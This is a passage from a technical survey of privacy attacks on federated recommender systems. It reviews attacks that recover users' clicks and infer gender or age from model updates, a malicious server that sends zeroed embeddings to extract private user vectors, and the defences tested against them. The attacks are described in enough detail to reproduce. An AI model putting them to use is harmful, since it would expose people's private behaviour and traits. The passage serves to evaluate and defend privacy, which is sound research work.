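Yuan and colleagues give no privacy budget (epsilon) for any of these noise levels, and they describe no cap on each user's influence, which differential privacy requires. Their noise made one particular attack harder but doesn't guarantee protection against others. A cap alone would not have made the guarantee strong. If each device had limited its change to a total length of 1, for instance, noise of 0.1 would correspond to an epsilon of nearly 300 for a single round, with the usual one in 100,000 chance of failure. That guarantee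 would be meaningless in practice, and every further round would weaken it.

Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2023) did use a cap and a stated privacy budget in *Inferring Communities of Interest in Collaborative Learning-based Recommender Systems*, but on a different recommender and against a different attack. With an epsilon of 100, which they regard as no real guarantee, the noise cut the hit ratio on MovieLens to about a third of its noise-free value.

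Noise of a fixed size may also protect less well against other attacks. He and colleagues describe CiCo-MIA, a later attack that builds its shadow model from several clients' interaction data. It kept about 30% of its strength when devices added noise.

### Where the learning happens

Fed-LightGCN was harder to attack than Fed-NCF. Yuan and colleagues suspected that this was because more of its learning took place in the user embeddings. These stay on the device, so the uploads should contain less information about the user. They measured how far the embeddings had moved from their starting values by the end of training. On MovieLens, the item embeddings moved much more than the user embeddings, especially in Fed-NCF, where they moved over forty times as far.

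They turned this into a defence by adding a penalty to each device's training objective, equal to a constant μ times the distance between the device's item embeddings and the ones the server sent. The penalty limits how far the item embeddings move, so the device has to fit its data by changing the user embedding instead. The table shows how far the item embeddings moved without the penalty and with μ = 1.

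| Average movement (L2 loss) | User, no penalty | Item, no penalty | User, μ = 1 | Item, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens | 0.0143 | 0.6088 | 0.1580 | 0.0004 |
| Fed-NCF, Steam | 0.0884 | 0.3144 | 0.0935 | 0.0005 |
| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.0994 | 0.0667 | 0.0994 | 0.0009 |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.4258 | 0.6396 | 0.4481 | 0.0099 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam | 0.2666 | 0.2231 | 0.2935 | 0.0058 |
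| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.2252 | 0.0717 | 0.2031 | 0.0081 |

The explanation fits MovieLens but is much weaker elsewhere. In three of the six rows, the user embeddings already moved more than the item embeddings without the penalty, and the attack still succeeded. Item embeddings moved least for Fed-NCF on Amazon, yet its F1 score of 0.65 was one of the highest. The penalty reduced item embedding movement in every row, but it clearly pushed learning into the user embedding only for Fed-NCF on MovieLens. On Amazon, the user embeddings moved no further with the penalty than without it.

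Yuan and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that the penalty reduced the attacker to random guessing "in all cases". They tried four values of μ, and the next table shows the one that weakened the attack most in each case.

| | F1, no penalty | Lowest F1 with penalty | Hit@10, no penalty | Hit@10 at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens | 0.59 | 0.21 (μ = 0.4) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
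| Fed-NCF, Steam | 0.67 | 0.21 (μ = 1) | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.65 | 0.31 (μ = 0.7) | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.39 | 0.17 (μ = 1) | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam | 0.60 | 0.22 (μ = 1) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.43 | 0.23 (μ = 0.1) | 0.18 | 0.19 |

On MovieLens the defence worked as claimed, with almost no loss in recommendation quality. On Amazon, the attack's F1 against Fed-NCF never fell below 0.31, which is 50% above random guessing. The attack on Fed-LightGCN fell close to random guessing on Steam only at the strongest setting, which reduced hits by a fifth. Strengthening the penalty on Fed-LightGCN from 0.1 to 1 on Amazon raised the attack's F1 from 0.23 to 0.33, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stronger penalty removes more information from the upload.

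A small movement can also reveal as much as a large one. Suppose the penalty is μ times the squared distance an item embedding moves from its starting point, and the user's data exert a constant pull g on the embedding. The embedding settles where the pull and the penalty balance, after moving by g/(2μ). Doubling μ halves the movement but doesn't change its direction, and a server that knows μ can recover g by multiplying the movement by 2μ. Noise would hide such a small movement, but the penalty adds none.

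The server would probably know μ, since it normally chooses the training settings, and it could train its shadow model with the same penalty. Yuan and colleagues describe no attacker that does this. If their server trained its shadow model without the penalty, the shadow items would move much further than the real ones regardless of their labels, and the server would learn little from comparing distances. Part of the drop in F1 may therefore be because the attacker had not adapted to the defence.

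The shared part of the model also shapes the part kept on the device. *Beyond Personalization* (2025), which is about accuracy, reports that the averaged item embeddings skew each person's private user embedding and make recommendations worse. It adds a correction matrix on the device to reduce this influence. Training adjusts the user and item embeddings to fit each other, so a designer can't simply move all the personal information into one of them.

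Recent designs still send the server what the shadow-model attack needs. In *FedHUR* (2026), a personalised recommender, each device keeps its user parameters but uploads its whole matrix of item embeddings after local training. The server multiplies each matrix by its own transpose to measure how similar each pair of items is in that user's model, then averages the results across devices.

### An attacker that compares users with one another

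Belal and colleagues tested a version of the same penalty against an attacker that adapts to the missing user embedding. This attacker starts with a set of items, such as health-related places or political videos, and looks for the group of users whose tastes match it most closely, rather than trying to find out which items each person clicked. In one example using New York check-ins, the attack picked out three people who made at least 68% of their daily visits to health-related places, compared with 6.7% for users overall.

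When devices send their complete models, including user embeddings, the server can use each model to score the chosen items. When the user embeddings stay private, the server trains an embedding for a made-up user who likes exactly those items. It combines this same embedding with each device's uploaded item embeddings to score the chosen items, then ranks the users by their scores. It also averages each user's uploads over the rounds to smooth out differences between early and late training.

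Belal and colleagues had the attacker look for the 50 users closest to a target set, using each user's training items as the target in turn. The recommender was generalised matrix factorisation, which is closely related to the dot-product model. The table compares sharing complete models with the strategy they call "Share less", which keeps the user embedding on the device and adds the penalty.

| Share of the group found | Complete models | User embedding private, with penalty | Random guessing |
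|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare check-ins | 44.9% | 40.1% | 3.6% |
| Gowalla check-ins | 57.3% | 41% | 5% |
| MovieLens | 57.4% | 39.4% | 5.3% |

Keeping the user embedding private and penalising changes to the item embeddings cut the attacker's accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points, but the attacker still did about seven to eleven times better than chance. The strategy also made recommendations 8.5% to 16% worse. With groups of ten, the attacker found 31% of the members, against 1% by chance. A second recommender, PRME, leaked less even without the strategy. With it, PRME's recommendations lost little or no accuracy, but the attack's accuracy also fell by less.

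The penalty probably did so little because the attack ranks users. If the penalty shrinks everybody's item movements by a similar factor, the ranking may not change much. These results don't contradict Yuan and colleagues' figures, since finding people with similar tastes is easier than listing a person's clicks. But for someone whose check-ins suggest an illness, being correctly grouped with similar users may be the harm that matters.

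### When hiding the user embedding does stop an attack

In the usual form of gradient inversion, the attacker knows every model parameter and searches only for the user's data. A private user embedding makes this harder. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?* that the attack reconstructs a user's data inaccurately when the user embedding stays on the device. This is the best experimental evidence that keeping the embedding private protects users in itself.

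They traced the failure to a lack of constraints, meaning that the upload doesn't contain enough information to rule out wrong answers. In the same way, Dina's first uploads didn't determine the length of her vector, which the star scale then fixed. Gradient inversion stops when it finds data that closely matches the upload, so with too few constraints it can return the wrong data and appear to have succeeded.

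Their method, MGradInv, requires one reconstruction to match the gradients from several training steps. The user's data are the same at each step, and the user embedding changes only as training on those data would change it, so each extra gradient adds more conditions than unknowns. Chai and colleagues used the same idea to prove that two uploads reveal a user's ratings, but they solved for the ratings, whereas MGradInv searches for data that fit the gradients. Deng and colleagues report that the additional gradients reduced reconstruction errors and kept the search from getting stuck in local optima.

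Using several gradients still clearly helped the attack when they were up to 230 steps apart, so skipping many rounds between uploads would not necessarily protect a device. The attack worked best early in training and got worse as the model converged. This is probably because the model's errors shrink as it learns, so later gradients are small and similar, and each extra one adds little. If so, the first few rounds are the most dangerous, and a defence that grows stronger only late in training would miss them.

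Deng and colleagues' result also means that a private user embedding obstructs a server much less once the server has several gradients from the same person instead of one. A server that could choose which items a device trains on might itself create some of the constraints that a single gradient lacks, but that would make it an active attacker.

### Guessing users from similar items

*FedCRF* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports very low leakage from a recommender that uploads only item embeddings. The recommender's participants are whole platforms, such as a kitchenware shop and a food shop, that want to learn from each other without sharing customers. Guo and colleagues assumed that an attacker intercepts the item embeddings and wants to know who bought a given item. The attacker finds the items with the most similar embeddings, looks up who interacted with them, and guesses that the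 same people bought the given item.

The F1 scores ranged from 0.009 to 0.054. They fell as the attacker consulted a larger number of similar items, which added more noise than information. Guo and colleagues concluded that an attacker cannot easily recover interactions from item embeddings alone and that the model protects users effectively.

The paper gives no score for random guessing, which makes its attack scores hard to interpret. The kitchenware data contain 137,799 interactions between 18,028 users and 9,560 items, so the average item has about 14 buyers. Picking 14 users at random would score about 0.0008, while the attack scored 0.0133 with one similar item, about 17 times as much. On a British online retailer's data, the attack scored 0.054, while random guessing would score about 0.009. These comparisons are rough because some items are far more popular than others, but on both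 datasets the attack did much better than chance and was still wrong about nearly everyone it named.

Even with a fair baseline, the test would be far from the situation of an individual phone user. Each platform's item embeddings combine the behaviour of thousands of customers, while in an ordinary federated recommender each upload comes from one user. The attacker also had to know who had interacted with the similar items, which is the kind of record federated learning is supposed to keep private. The experiment therefore measures how well one item's buyers predict another's, and a low score is weak evidence of what a server could learn from a single user's update.

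## Experiments: inferring gender, age and other traits from recommender updates

A server can infer that a user is probably a woman without being sure of any single film she watched, because tastes differ slightly between groups and many small differences add up. If each of ten films is 1.5 times as likely to appear in a woman's history as in a man's, seeing one of them shifts even odds to 3 to 2, and seeing all ten shifts them to about 58 to 1, assuming the choices are independent. If the server has to guess what the user watched and four in ten guesses are wrong, the odds still reach roughly 14 to 1. Real choices are not independent, so the odds shift less in practice, but errors that make a list of clicks unreliable do less harm to an inference based on the whole list.

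Recommenders pick up these differences even when their training data doesn't include gender. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) explain in *RAID* that user embeddings capture private traits because those traits correlate with what people choose. They cite earlier work that predicted gender from film ratings with logistic regression, a simple classifier. Training also fits the shared part of the model to these tastes. In a dot-product recommender, every item update points along the user embedding, as Dina's did. A server could therefore notice that her vector points the same way as those of users it knows are women, even without working out the vector's length.

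### The standard attack

Attribute inference is usually an ordinary classification problem, in recommenders as in networks trained on motion-sensor readings:

1. The server follows the protocol and keeps each device's update.
2. It learns the traits of a minority of users, usually 10% or 20%, who volunteer or sell that information.
3. It trains a classifier to predict the trait from the update.
4. It applies the classifier to everyone else.

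Researchers run the attack on public datasets that list everyone's traits, hide most of them from the attacker, and count the correct guesses. This count can mislead. About 72% of the people in the million-rating MovieLens set are men, so an attacker who always answers "man" is right about 72% of the time without learning anything. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of men and the share of women the attacker gets right, which would be 0.5 for this attacker. *AUC* is the chance that the attacker ranks a random person of one gender above a random person of the other, and it is also 0.5 for an attacker with no information.

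The "micro" version of F1 is the same as plain accuracy here, and it can be misleading. In *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024), after one defence was applied, an attacker guessing among three age groups had an F1 of 0.566 but a balanced accuracy of 0.333, which is what always naming the largest group would give.

### Which part of the model leaks most

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Yuan and Yin, 2022) ran the attack on a recommender with three components. The user component turns facts about the user into a user embedding and blends in the embeddings of items the user chose. The item component produces the item embeddings. The third component, a two-layer scoring network, combines the user and item embeddings to estimate the probability that the user will want the item.

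The finished user embedding stays on the device, but devices send all three components to the server, including the weights that produce the embedding. The study therefore compares different ways a designer could divide the model into shared and local parts, and does not test a system that already keeps some parts local.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker subtracted the new parameters from the old ones, divided the differences by the learning rate, and fed all the results to a three-layer neural network. The experiments used two MovieLens datasets, with 943 and 6,039 users.

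| Attacker's F1 | 943 users, 10% known | 943 users, 20% known | 6,039 users, 10% known | 6,039 users, 20% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.677 | 0.708 | 0.684 | 0.682 |
| Age (three groups) | 0.528 | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.570 |

Zhang and colleagues report that their attack clearly beat random guessing, but they show the random scores only in a chart and do not say which version of F1 they used. If they used micro F1, always answering "man" would have beaten their attack on gender. If they averaged F1 over the two genders, always answering "man" would score only about 0.42, and the attack's score of 0.68 would indicate a substantial leak. Later studies with clearer measures also found real leaks, which makes the second reading more likely.

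They then attacked each component separately. The user component leaked the most, and they attributed this to its direct processing of the user's details and its mixing in of items that similar people also chose. The scoring network also leaked a good deal, although it receives no user details directly, and its first layer leaked more than its last. Keeping the user component on the device would remove the largest leak but not the others.

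Almost every split recommender shares the item component, but it is unclear how much that component leaks. Zhang and colleagues ranked it as the second leakiest part in their formula for adding noise, yet in their experiments they gave it the least noise, as if it were the safest.

Their recommender also has a more direct leak that needs no classifier. Its inputs include the user's gender, age and occupation. Gender takes up two input slots, one set to 1 and the other to 0, and training doesn't change the weights attached to a slot set to 0. A woman's update therefore leaves the weights for "man" unchanged, so a server that receives it without added noise can tell her gender from which weights changed. McMahan and colleagues described the same weakness in models whose input is a list of typed words.

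Extra training steps would not hide this, because a user's traits stay the same throughout training. Zhang and colleagues left out occupation because earlier attacks had failed to sort people into its 21 categories, yet a server could read it from the weights just as easily. Their F1 scores therefore measure what a general-purpose classifier found with fewer than a hundred known users in the smaller dataset, and the update contained more information than that. A designer can prevent this particular leak by leaving traits out of the input, but traits would still correlate with tastes.

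### Sharing only the item embeddings

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, in *Privacy-Aware Representation Decoupling in Federated Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, tested recommenders that do not use people's traits to make predictions. These included Fed-NCF, which Yuan and colleagues had also attacked, and PFedRec. Fed-NCF devices share the scoring network and item embeddings, while each PFedRec device keeps its own scoring network and sends only item embeddings.

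The attacker is a passive server that knows the traits of 20% of users. The paper also assumes that the server has worked out which items each user clicked by comparing the item embeddings it sent with those it got back. The server averages the device's embeddings of those items and feeds the result to a classifier. The classifier also takes a user vector as input, and the paper does not explain what is used when the device sends none. PFedRec is therefore the clearer test, because its server receives only item embeddings.

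| Attack score | Random guessing | Fed-NCF | PFedRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (AUC), MovieLens, 943 users | 0.515 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Gender (AUC), MovieLens, 6,040 users | 0.506 | 0.825 | 0.805 |
| Occupation (micro-F1), MovieLens, 6,040 users | 0.074 | 0.195 | 0.196 |
| Gender (AUC), Taobao, 3,198 users | 0.503 | not trainable | 0.593 |
| Age (micro-F1, seven groups), Taobao | 0.230 | not trainable | 0.398 |

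On MovieLens, keeping the scoring network private made almost no difference to the leak. This is the most direct evidence that a recommender can keep everything except its item embeddings on the device and still reveal its users' gender. The leak was weaker on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where the average user had only 15 interactions. The random guesser in the table picks each answer in proportion to how common it is, so always guessing the most common answer would score higher on age and occupation.

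The assumption about clicks may make this attacker stronger than a real one, since about four in ten of the items that Yuan and colleagues' server flagged were wrong. Some of the leak that Zhao and colleagues measured may also come from knowing which items to average, not from the embedding values.

Even with encryption, the server could see which items each user sent updates for, and that list alone can reveal age and gender. To protect these traits, Chai and colleagues went on to develop a method that sorts users into clusters and gives each user a list of items to upload that resembles another user's. It chooses the lists to reveal as little as possible about the trait, within limits on how many real ratings are lost and how many extra items are sent. This reduced the attack's accuracy by up to 16.7%, while the recommender's rating errors grew by 2.4%.

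### Adding more noise where the leak is worse

Zhang and colleagues proposed an *adaptive noise* defence. Each device limits every parameter to between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds random noise before sending it. The noise is about twice as strong on the user component as on the item component. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, with 10% of users known, the attacker's F1 fell from 0.677 to 0.559 for gender and from 0.528 to 0.429 for age.

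Varying the noise across components preserved some recommendation quality. The held-out film appeared in the top 20 suggestions for 10.3% of users with adaptive noise, compared with 6.7% with the strongest noise on every component and 10.5% with the weakest. But the protection depended on the attacker. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the trait of the known users with the most similar updates, still scored 0.613 on gender. The privacy budget of 30 to 60 per parameter is also far too large for a meaningful guarantee.

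Two other groups later tested adaptive noise on Fed-NCF and found that it had much greater drawbacks. The table shows results for the larger MovieLens dataset. The attack measures differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Tested by | Attack on gender, before and after noise | Recommendation quality, before and after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | F1 0.676 → 0.658 | Hit@20 0.076 → 0.074 (3% worse) |
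| Zhao and colleagues | AUC 0.825 → 0.799 | Recall@10 0.169 → 0.130 (23% worse) |
| Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *FedAU2* | Balanced accuracy 0.703 → 0.618 | Hit@10 0.666 → 0.553 (17% worse) |

Zhao and colleagues compared adding noise with stopping training early, at a point where the recommendations were about as poor as those with noise. The attacker's AUC was 0.807 with early stopping and only slightly lower, 0.799, with noise. On this dataset, most of the apparent protection from noise came from the model having learned less about everybody.

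### Training the model to forget a trait

*Attribute unlearning* removes information about one trait while trying to preserve the rest of a person's tastes. In the common adversarial method, a small classifier learns to predict the trait from an embedding, while the recommender learns both to make good suggestions and to prevent the classifier from succeeding. Liang and colleagues used the same idea on their census records.

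Zhao and colleagues' version, PARD, gives each user two vectors. The device sends the first to the server with the item embeddings, and adversarial training removes the trait from both. The second vector stays on the device, along with the scoring network and the classifiers. Training encourages this vector to encode the trait so that recommendations can still use it.

UC-FedRec, the recommender in Hu and Song's *User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack* (2023), lets users choose which traits to hide, but it removes information about those traits only from the user embeddings. The attacker in their experiment classifies the learned user embeddings, so the experiment assumes that those embeddings are exposed. Zhao and colleagues compared the two systems against their own attack, which also uses item embeddings.

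| Fed-NCF on MovieLens | Gender AUC, 943 users | Gender AUC, 6,040 users | Recall@10, 943 users | Recall@10, 6,040 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.628 | 0.169 |
| UC-FedRec | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.630 | 0.164 |
| PARD | 0.578 | 0.737 | 0.633 | 0.181 |

UC-FedRec barely reduced recommendation quality here, but it also protected little on the smaller dataset. On a graph-based recommender with the same users, the attack did better against UC-FedRec (0.724) than against no defence (0.697). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the item embeddings, which UC-FedRec does not change. PARD protected users better and improved the recommendations, probably because each device has its own scoring network and second vector. But on the larger dataset the attack still reached an AUC of 0.737 against PARD, well above chance.

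On Taobao, PARD lowered the gender AUC to 0.441, below the 0.5 of random guessing. This protects users slightly less than an AUC of 0.5 would, since an attacker who noticed the pattern among the known users could reverse every answer and score 0.559. PARD also requires its volunteers to let the server and every device read their vectors and traits, because each device needs these to train its classifiers.

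Zhao and colleagues also tested the two halves of PARD separately on the smaller MovieLens set. Adding the local vector and training it to hold the trait barely changed the attacker's score on age (0.641 against 0.642), so storing the trait on the device did not remove it from the shared part. Training the shared part to hide the trait lowered the score to 0.584.

### When the attacker is given the user embedding

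Li and colleagues designed FedAU2 for recommenders in which each device belongs to one person. They state that the user embedding stays on the device, but their main experiment gives it to an outside attacker, who also knows the traits of 20% of users. The results therefore measure what an attacker could infer after obtaining the embeddings, for instance from a stolen phone, and do not show what a server could learn from item updates.

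The FedAU2 experiments balanced the numbers of men and women, so chance is 0.5. For Fed-NCF on the larger MovieLens set, FedAU2 cut the attacker's balanced accuracy on gender from 0.703 to 0.514. The share of users whose held-out film appeared in the top ten recommendations also fell, from 66.6% to 62.3%. For FedRAP, a recommender that gives every user a private adjustment to each item embedding, the attacker's balanced accuracy fell only from 0.709 to 0.628, with no loss in recommendation quality.

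For a split system, the more relevant finding is that the unlearning process can itself reveal the trait. In FedAU2, devices train the adversarial classifier together by sending its updates to the server, and each device uses its user's real trait as the correct answer. Suppose the classifier gives a woman a 0.7 probability of being a man. The update to the final weights for each answer is proportional to the predicted probability minus the true value, which is 0.7 for "man" and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for "woman". Only the true answer has a negative value, so the sign reveals her gender.

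Li and colleagues applied gradient inversion to these updates and recovered gender with up to 90% accuracy on FedVAE, another recommender. An attacker who held the FedVAE user embeddings reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.720. Without further protection, trying to remove gender from a private embedding would therefore have revealed more about gender to the server than the embedding itself. FedAU2 scrambles the signs by multiplying the inputs to the last layer by random numbers, some of them negative, and this lowered the attack's accuracy to 58%. PARD avoids this leak by never sending its classifiers.

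### How far the results carry

All of these attacks learn from people whose traits the server knows, and the researchers chose those people at random. Real volunteers would differ from people who refuse to share their traits, so a classifier trained on volunteers might do worse on those who refuse. The datasets are also small and favour the attacker, since everyone in MovieLens had rated at least 20 films. Zhang and colleagues attacked a fully trained model, whereas a phone in a very large system may send only one update, at any stage of training.

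Gender and age are also easier to infer than most of the traits people want to hide, because every group is large. If 2% of 1,000 users have a condition, an attacker who is right 80% of the time would correctly flag 16 of the 20 who have it and wrongly flag 196 of the other 980. Only about one in thirteen flagged users would have the condition, but that is still nearly four times the rate among all users, which could be enough for an advertiser or an insurer to treat the flagged group differently.

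## A server that alters what it sends: a proof and an experiment

In the attacks so far, the server sent out the genuine model and studied the replies. But the server also controls the item embeddings, the weights of any shared network and, in a shop or a search engine, the items themselves. By choosing these to suit an attack, it can remove some of the unknowns that protect a user's data.

A company that runs a recommender may not want to alter the weights it sends to devices, but anyone who breaks into its server, even briefly, could do so, and devices cannot see what happens there. *ARES* (2026) gives this as a reason to worry about its attack, which reconstructs training examples by altering those weights.

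### Learning the vector instead of the clicks

In a 2020 workshop paper, *PAC Identifiability in Federated Personalization*, London asked whether a server can learn the local part of a model from updates to the shared part. The user embedding in one way reveals more than a list of clicks, because it also predicts what the user would think of items they have never seen.

In London's model, the label y is +1 if a user likes an item and −1 if not. The device predicts y from the sign of u·v, where u is the private user embedding and v is the item's embedding. London calls a user *PAC identifiable* (from "probably approximately correct" in learning theory) if the server can probably obtain an approximately correct copy of u after a reasonable number of rounds.

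The formal version starts from a tolerance q and a failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the server must be able to produce an estimate û for which

(1/I) Σᵢ 1[sign(û·vᵢ) ≠ sign(u·vᵢ)] ≤ q.

Here I is the number of items in the catalogue, and the bracket counts an item whenever û and u disagree about it. The number of rounds, T, may grow only as a polynomial in 1/q and 1/δ, so a demand for more accuracy cannot make the attack astronomically long. (London's symbol for q is ε, which here already means a privacy budget.)

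The estimate û only has to get the signs right, so any positive multiple of u is a perfect answer. At worst, its errors add to those of u, so if û disagrees with u about 5% of items and u is wrong about 10% of the user's real tastes, û is wrong about at most 15%. London also points out that a user who is not identifiable in this sense may still be exposed, because gradients can leak data even when u predicts badly.

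### Sending a catalogue of zeros

London assumes that the training error has the form ℓ(y u·v), as the log loss commonly used for click prediction does. With ℓ′ for the slope of ℓ, the two gradients are

- for the user embedding, ℓ′(y u·v) y v
- for the item embedding, ℓ′(y u·v) y u.

Suppose the server sets every item embedding to zero and asks for a single training step. The gradient for u is a multiple of v, so it is zero, and the private vector stays where it was. Every prediction u·v is also zero, so the slope is ℓ′(0) for every item. With a learning rate of α, the device returns

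Δv = −α ℓ′(0) y u

for each item in its batch. The server knows α, and it knows ℓ′(0), which is −½ for log loss. Every returned embedding is therefore a known multiple of u, except that the label may have reversed it. One round of Dina's genuine updates left the length of her vector open, because the server did not know the size of her errors. Zeros fix the size of every error in advance.

Only the sign remains undetermined, and London resolves it by assuming that a user likes fewer than half of the items in their data. This is usually safe, because most catalogues are full of things that any one person doesn't want. The argument works equally well for a user who likes more than half, as long as the server knows which case applies.

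An invented user, Emil, has the private vector (1, −2). His phone trains on ten items, two of which he likes, using log loss and a learning rate of 0.2. It sends back (0.1, −0.2) for each liked item and (−0.1, 0.2) for each of the other eight. London's server adds up all ten, which gives (−0.6, 1.2), and divides by αℓ′(0) times the number of examples, a product of −1. The result, (0.6, −1.2), is 0.6 times Emil's vector and produces the same prediction as his own vector for every item in the catalogue.

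A server that looked at the items one by one would learn more than London's proof requires. Most of the items moved by (−0.1, 0.2), so Emil's vector, including its length, must be (1, −2). He likes the two items that moved the opposite way.

The same method works on star ratings. If Dina's phone received zeros in place of her two films, its model would predict 0 for both, and her errors would equal her ratings. The phone would upload (4, 8) and (3, 6), which are in the ratio 4 to 3. On a scale of whole stars from 1 to 5, only the ratings 4 and 3 have that ratio, so the server would have her vector and her ratings after one round.

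When the attack is over, the server can send the genuine embeddings with an instruction to take no training steps. Emil's app then works as it did before, with his vector unchanged.

### How many rounds it takes

A random batch may happen to contain more liked items than disliked ones, and the server would then get the sign wrong. More rounds make that less likely. London used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample's average strays from the true average, to prove that the server succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

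T ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (B(1 − 2p)²),

where B is the batch size and p is the share of items the user likes. For a batch of 10 and a 1% chance of failure, the top of the fraction is 2 × 4.605 = 9.21, and dividing by B leaves 0.921.

| Share of items the user likes | (1 − 2p)² | Rounds that guarantee success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 3 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 24 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 93 |

The guarantee is cautious, because if the labels behave like independent draws, two rounds are enough at 20% and about 14 at 40%. London draws attention to the top of the table because people with narrow tastes are the easiest to identify, and their tastes are the most likely to reveal something specific about them.

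In another version of the protocol, the device goes through all its data once instead of drawing a random batch. The balance of likes and dislikes is then the same every time, so the server can determine the sign with certainty from a single round.

### Why noise only delays this server

London next had the device add fresh random noise to every embedding it returns. Because the zeros keep u still, each round gives the server a new measurement of the same vector. The noise has an average of zero, so it shrinks as the server averages more rounds, while the vector does not. For the version that works through all the data, the number of rounds needed is

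T ≥ 2σ²M² ln(2I/δ) / (N(α(1 − 2p) ℓ′(0) τ)²).

Here σ is the noise scale, M is the length of the longest item embedding and N is the number of items in the user's data. The last symbol, τ, is a score threshold. At most a share q of the catalogue has a score u·v between −τ and τ, and the server may get those items wrong.

In an invented example, the catalogue has 10,000 items, embeddings are no longer than 1, and the user has labelled 100 items and liked 20. We set α = 0.1, τ = 0.1, log loss and a 1% chance of failure. With a noise scale of σ = 0.01, the server needs 4 rounds. With σ = 0.1, it needs 323, because the number of rounds grows with σ².

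In London's protocol the device adds noise only to the embeddings that changed, to save traffic. So the server can still see which items the user has labelled, whatever the noise scale.

This is consistent with differential privacy, because the privacy budgets of successive replies add up, and a device that answers hundreds of requests has little of its guarantee left. A device that stopped answering after a fixed number of rounds would limit T, and therefore the server's accuracy. London's device always answers, and London omits the cap on each update that a formal guarantee would need.

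### Where the proof stops

London concedes that the assumptions may be too simple. The model is linear, ignores context such as the time of day, and sorts everything into likes and dislikes. London describes the attack as crude and easy to detect, since a device only has to check whether all its item embeddings are zero. Very small random embeddings would produce nearly the same replies and pass that check, but a device that remembered the previous round's embeddings would still notice that they had suddenly shrunk.

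London also acknowledges that cryptography that hides individual updates would certainly stop this attack. The paper conjectures, without proof, that some other attack will defeat more sophisticated protections.

What the server learns also depends on the device's optimiser. Many recommenders use Adam, whose first step moves every parameter by about the same amount. A server that sent zeros to a device using Adam would learn the sign of each entry in u and which items the user likes, but not the sizes of the entries.

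The trick also needs a local part that persists between rounds. Ammad-ud-din and colleagues' recommender computes a new user embedding from the item embeddings it receives, so if the server sent zeros, the device would return zeros. A passive server can already extract that embedding from the recommender's ordinary updates, but the example shows that the right choice of false parameters depends on how the device trains.

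London's argument does not cover fine-tuning, a kind of personalisation in which everybody trains one shared model and each participant adapts a private copy after the federated training has ended. Kanani, Marathe and colleagues (2021) replied to London in *Private Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Extracting Vaccine Adverse Event Mentions* with a proof that such a participant is not PAC identifiable. The private model does not exist until the last update has been sent, so no update can depend on it, and nothing remains of an update once the server removes the shared model's contribution.

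That rules out the method London used, but the proof covers only servers that try to extract the private model from the update itself. The updates still depend on the participant's data, so a server that reconstructed those data could fine-tune its own copy of the shared model and get something close to the private one. Kanani and colleagues accept that updates can leak data, and recommend adding noise for participants who do not trust the server.

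Fine-tuning also helped offset the performance lost to that noise. The task was to find mentions of side effects in vaccine reports, with each manufacturer as one participant. Noise reduced the shared model's average F1 by about 25%. After fine-tuning, the noisy system did about 25% better on average than models that manufacturers trained alone. Without noise, fine-tuning made most participants' results worse.

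### Searching for the clicks

London attacked a linear model in theory. In *RAIFLE*, Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr (2025) attacked working recommenders and search rankers to recover the user's interactions. They started from the fact that in these systems the server supplies the items and the user adds only a reaction to them. In most federated learning, the data belong to the user and the server has no control over them.

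The RAIFLE attack is a form of gradient inversion. The server starts with random guesses about which items the user clicked. It then repeatedly simulates the device's training on those guesses, calculates how a small change in each guess would bring the simulated update closer to the real one, and adjusts all the guesses at once.

These adjustments are small, so the server treats a click as a continuous value instead of a yes or no. It needs this modified training procedure only for its own simulations, and the devices train as usual. Yuan and colleagues' passive server also simulated training, but it could only keep or redraw whole labels and could not calculate which ones to change.

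A private user embedding adds a second unknown to the simulation. RAIFLE starts with a random embedding and adjusts it along with the clicks to reduce the distance between the simulated and real network weights plus the average distance between the simulated and real item embeddings.

### Recommenders: near-complete recovery without altering anything

Pham and colleagues tried this on Fed-NCF, with the same MovieLens and Steam data and ratio of negative samples as Yuan and colleagues. The server altered nothing in this experiment, so the results describe a passive attacker. The last two rows add Yuan and colleagues' penalty on the movement of item embeddings.

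| F1 on Fed-NCF | Yuan and colleagues' attack | RAIFLE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, no defence | 0.593 | 0.983 |
| Steam, no defence | 0.671 | 0.923 |
| MovieLens, with the penalty | 0.215 | 0.382 |
| Steam, with the penalty | 0.206 | 0.316 |

The penalty that had reduced the earlier attacker to chance, about 0.2, left this one well above chance. Pham and colleagues found that the server could do the reconstruction from the item embeddings alone, so keeping the scoring network on the device would not have helped on its own.

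The average AUC was 0.998 on MovieLens and 0.960 on Steam. On Steam the median was 1.000 and the standard deviation was 0.190, which is almost the largest possible with an average of 0.960. Nearly all users must therefore have scored close to 1 or close to 0, where 0 means that the search ranked every clicked item below every padding item. For about one Steam user in 25, the search seems to have separated the items correctly but swapped the labels. London's server faced the same choice of sign. A server that expects one listed item in five to be real would find four in five marked as real, and could then reverse the labels.

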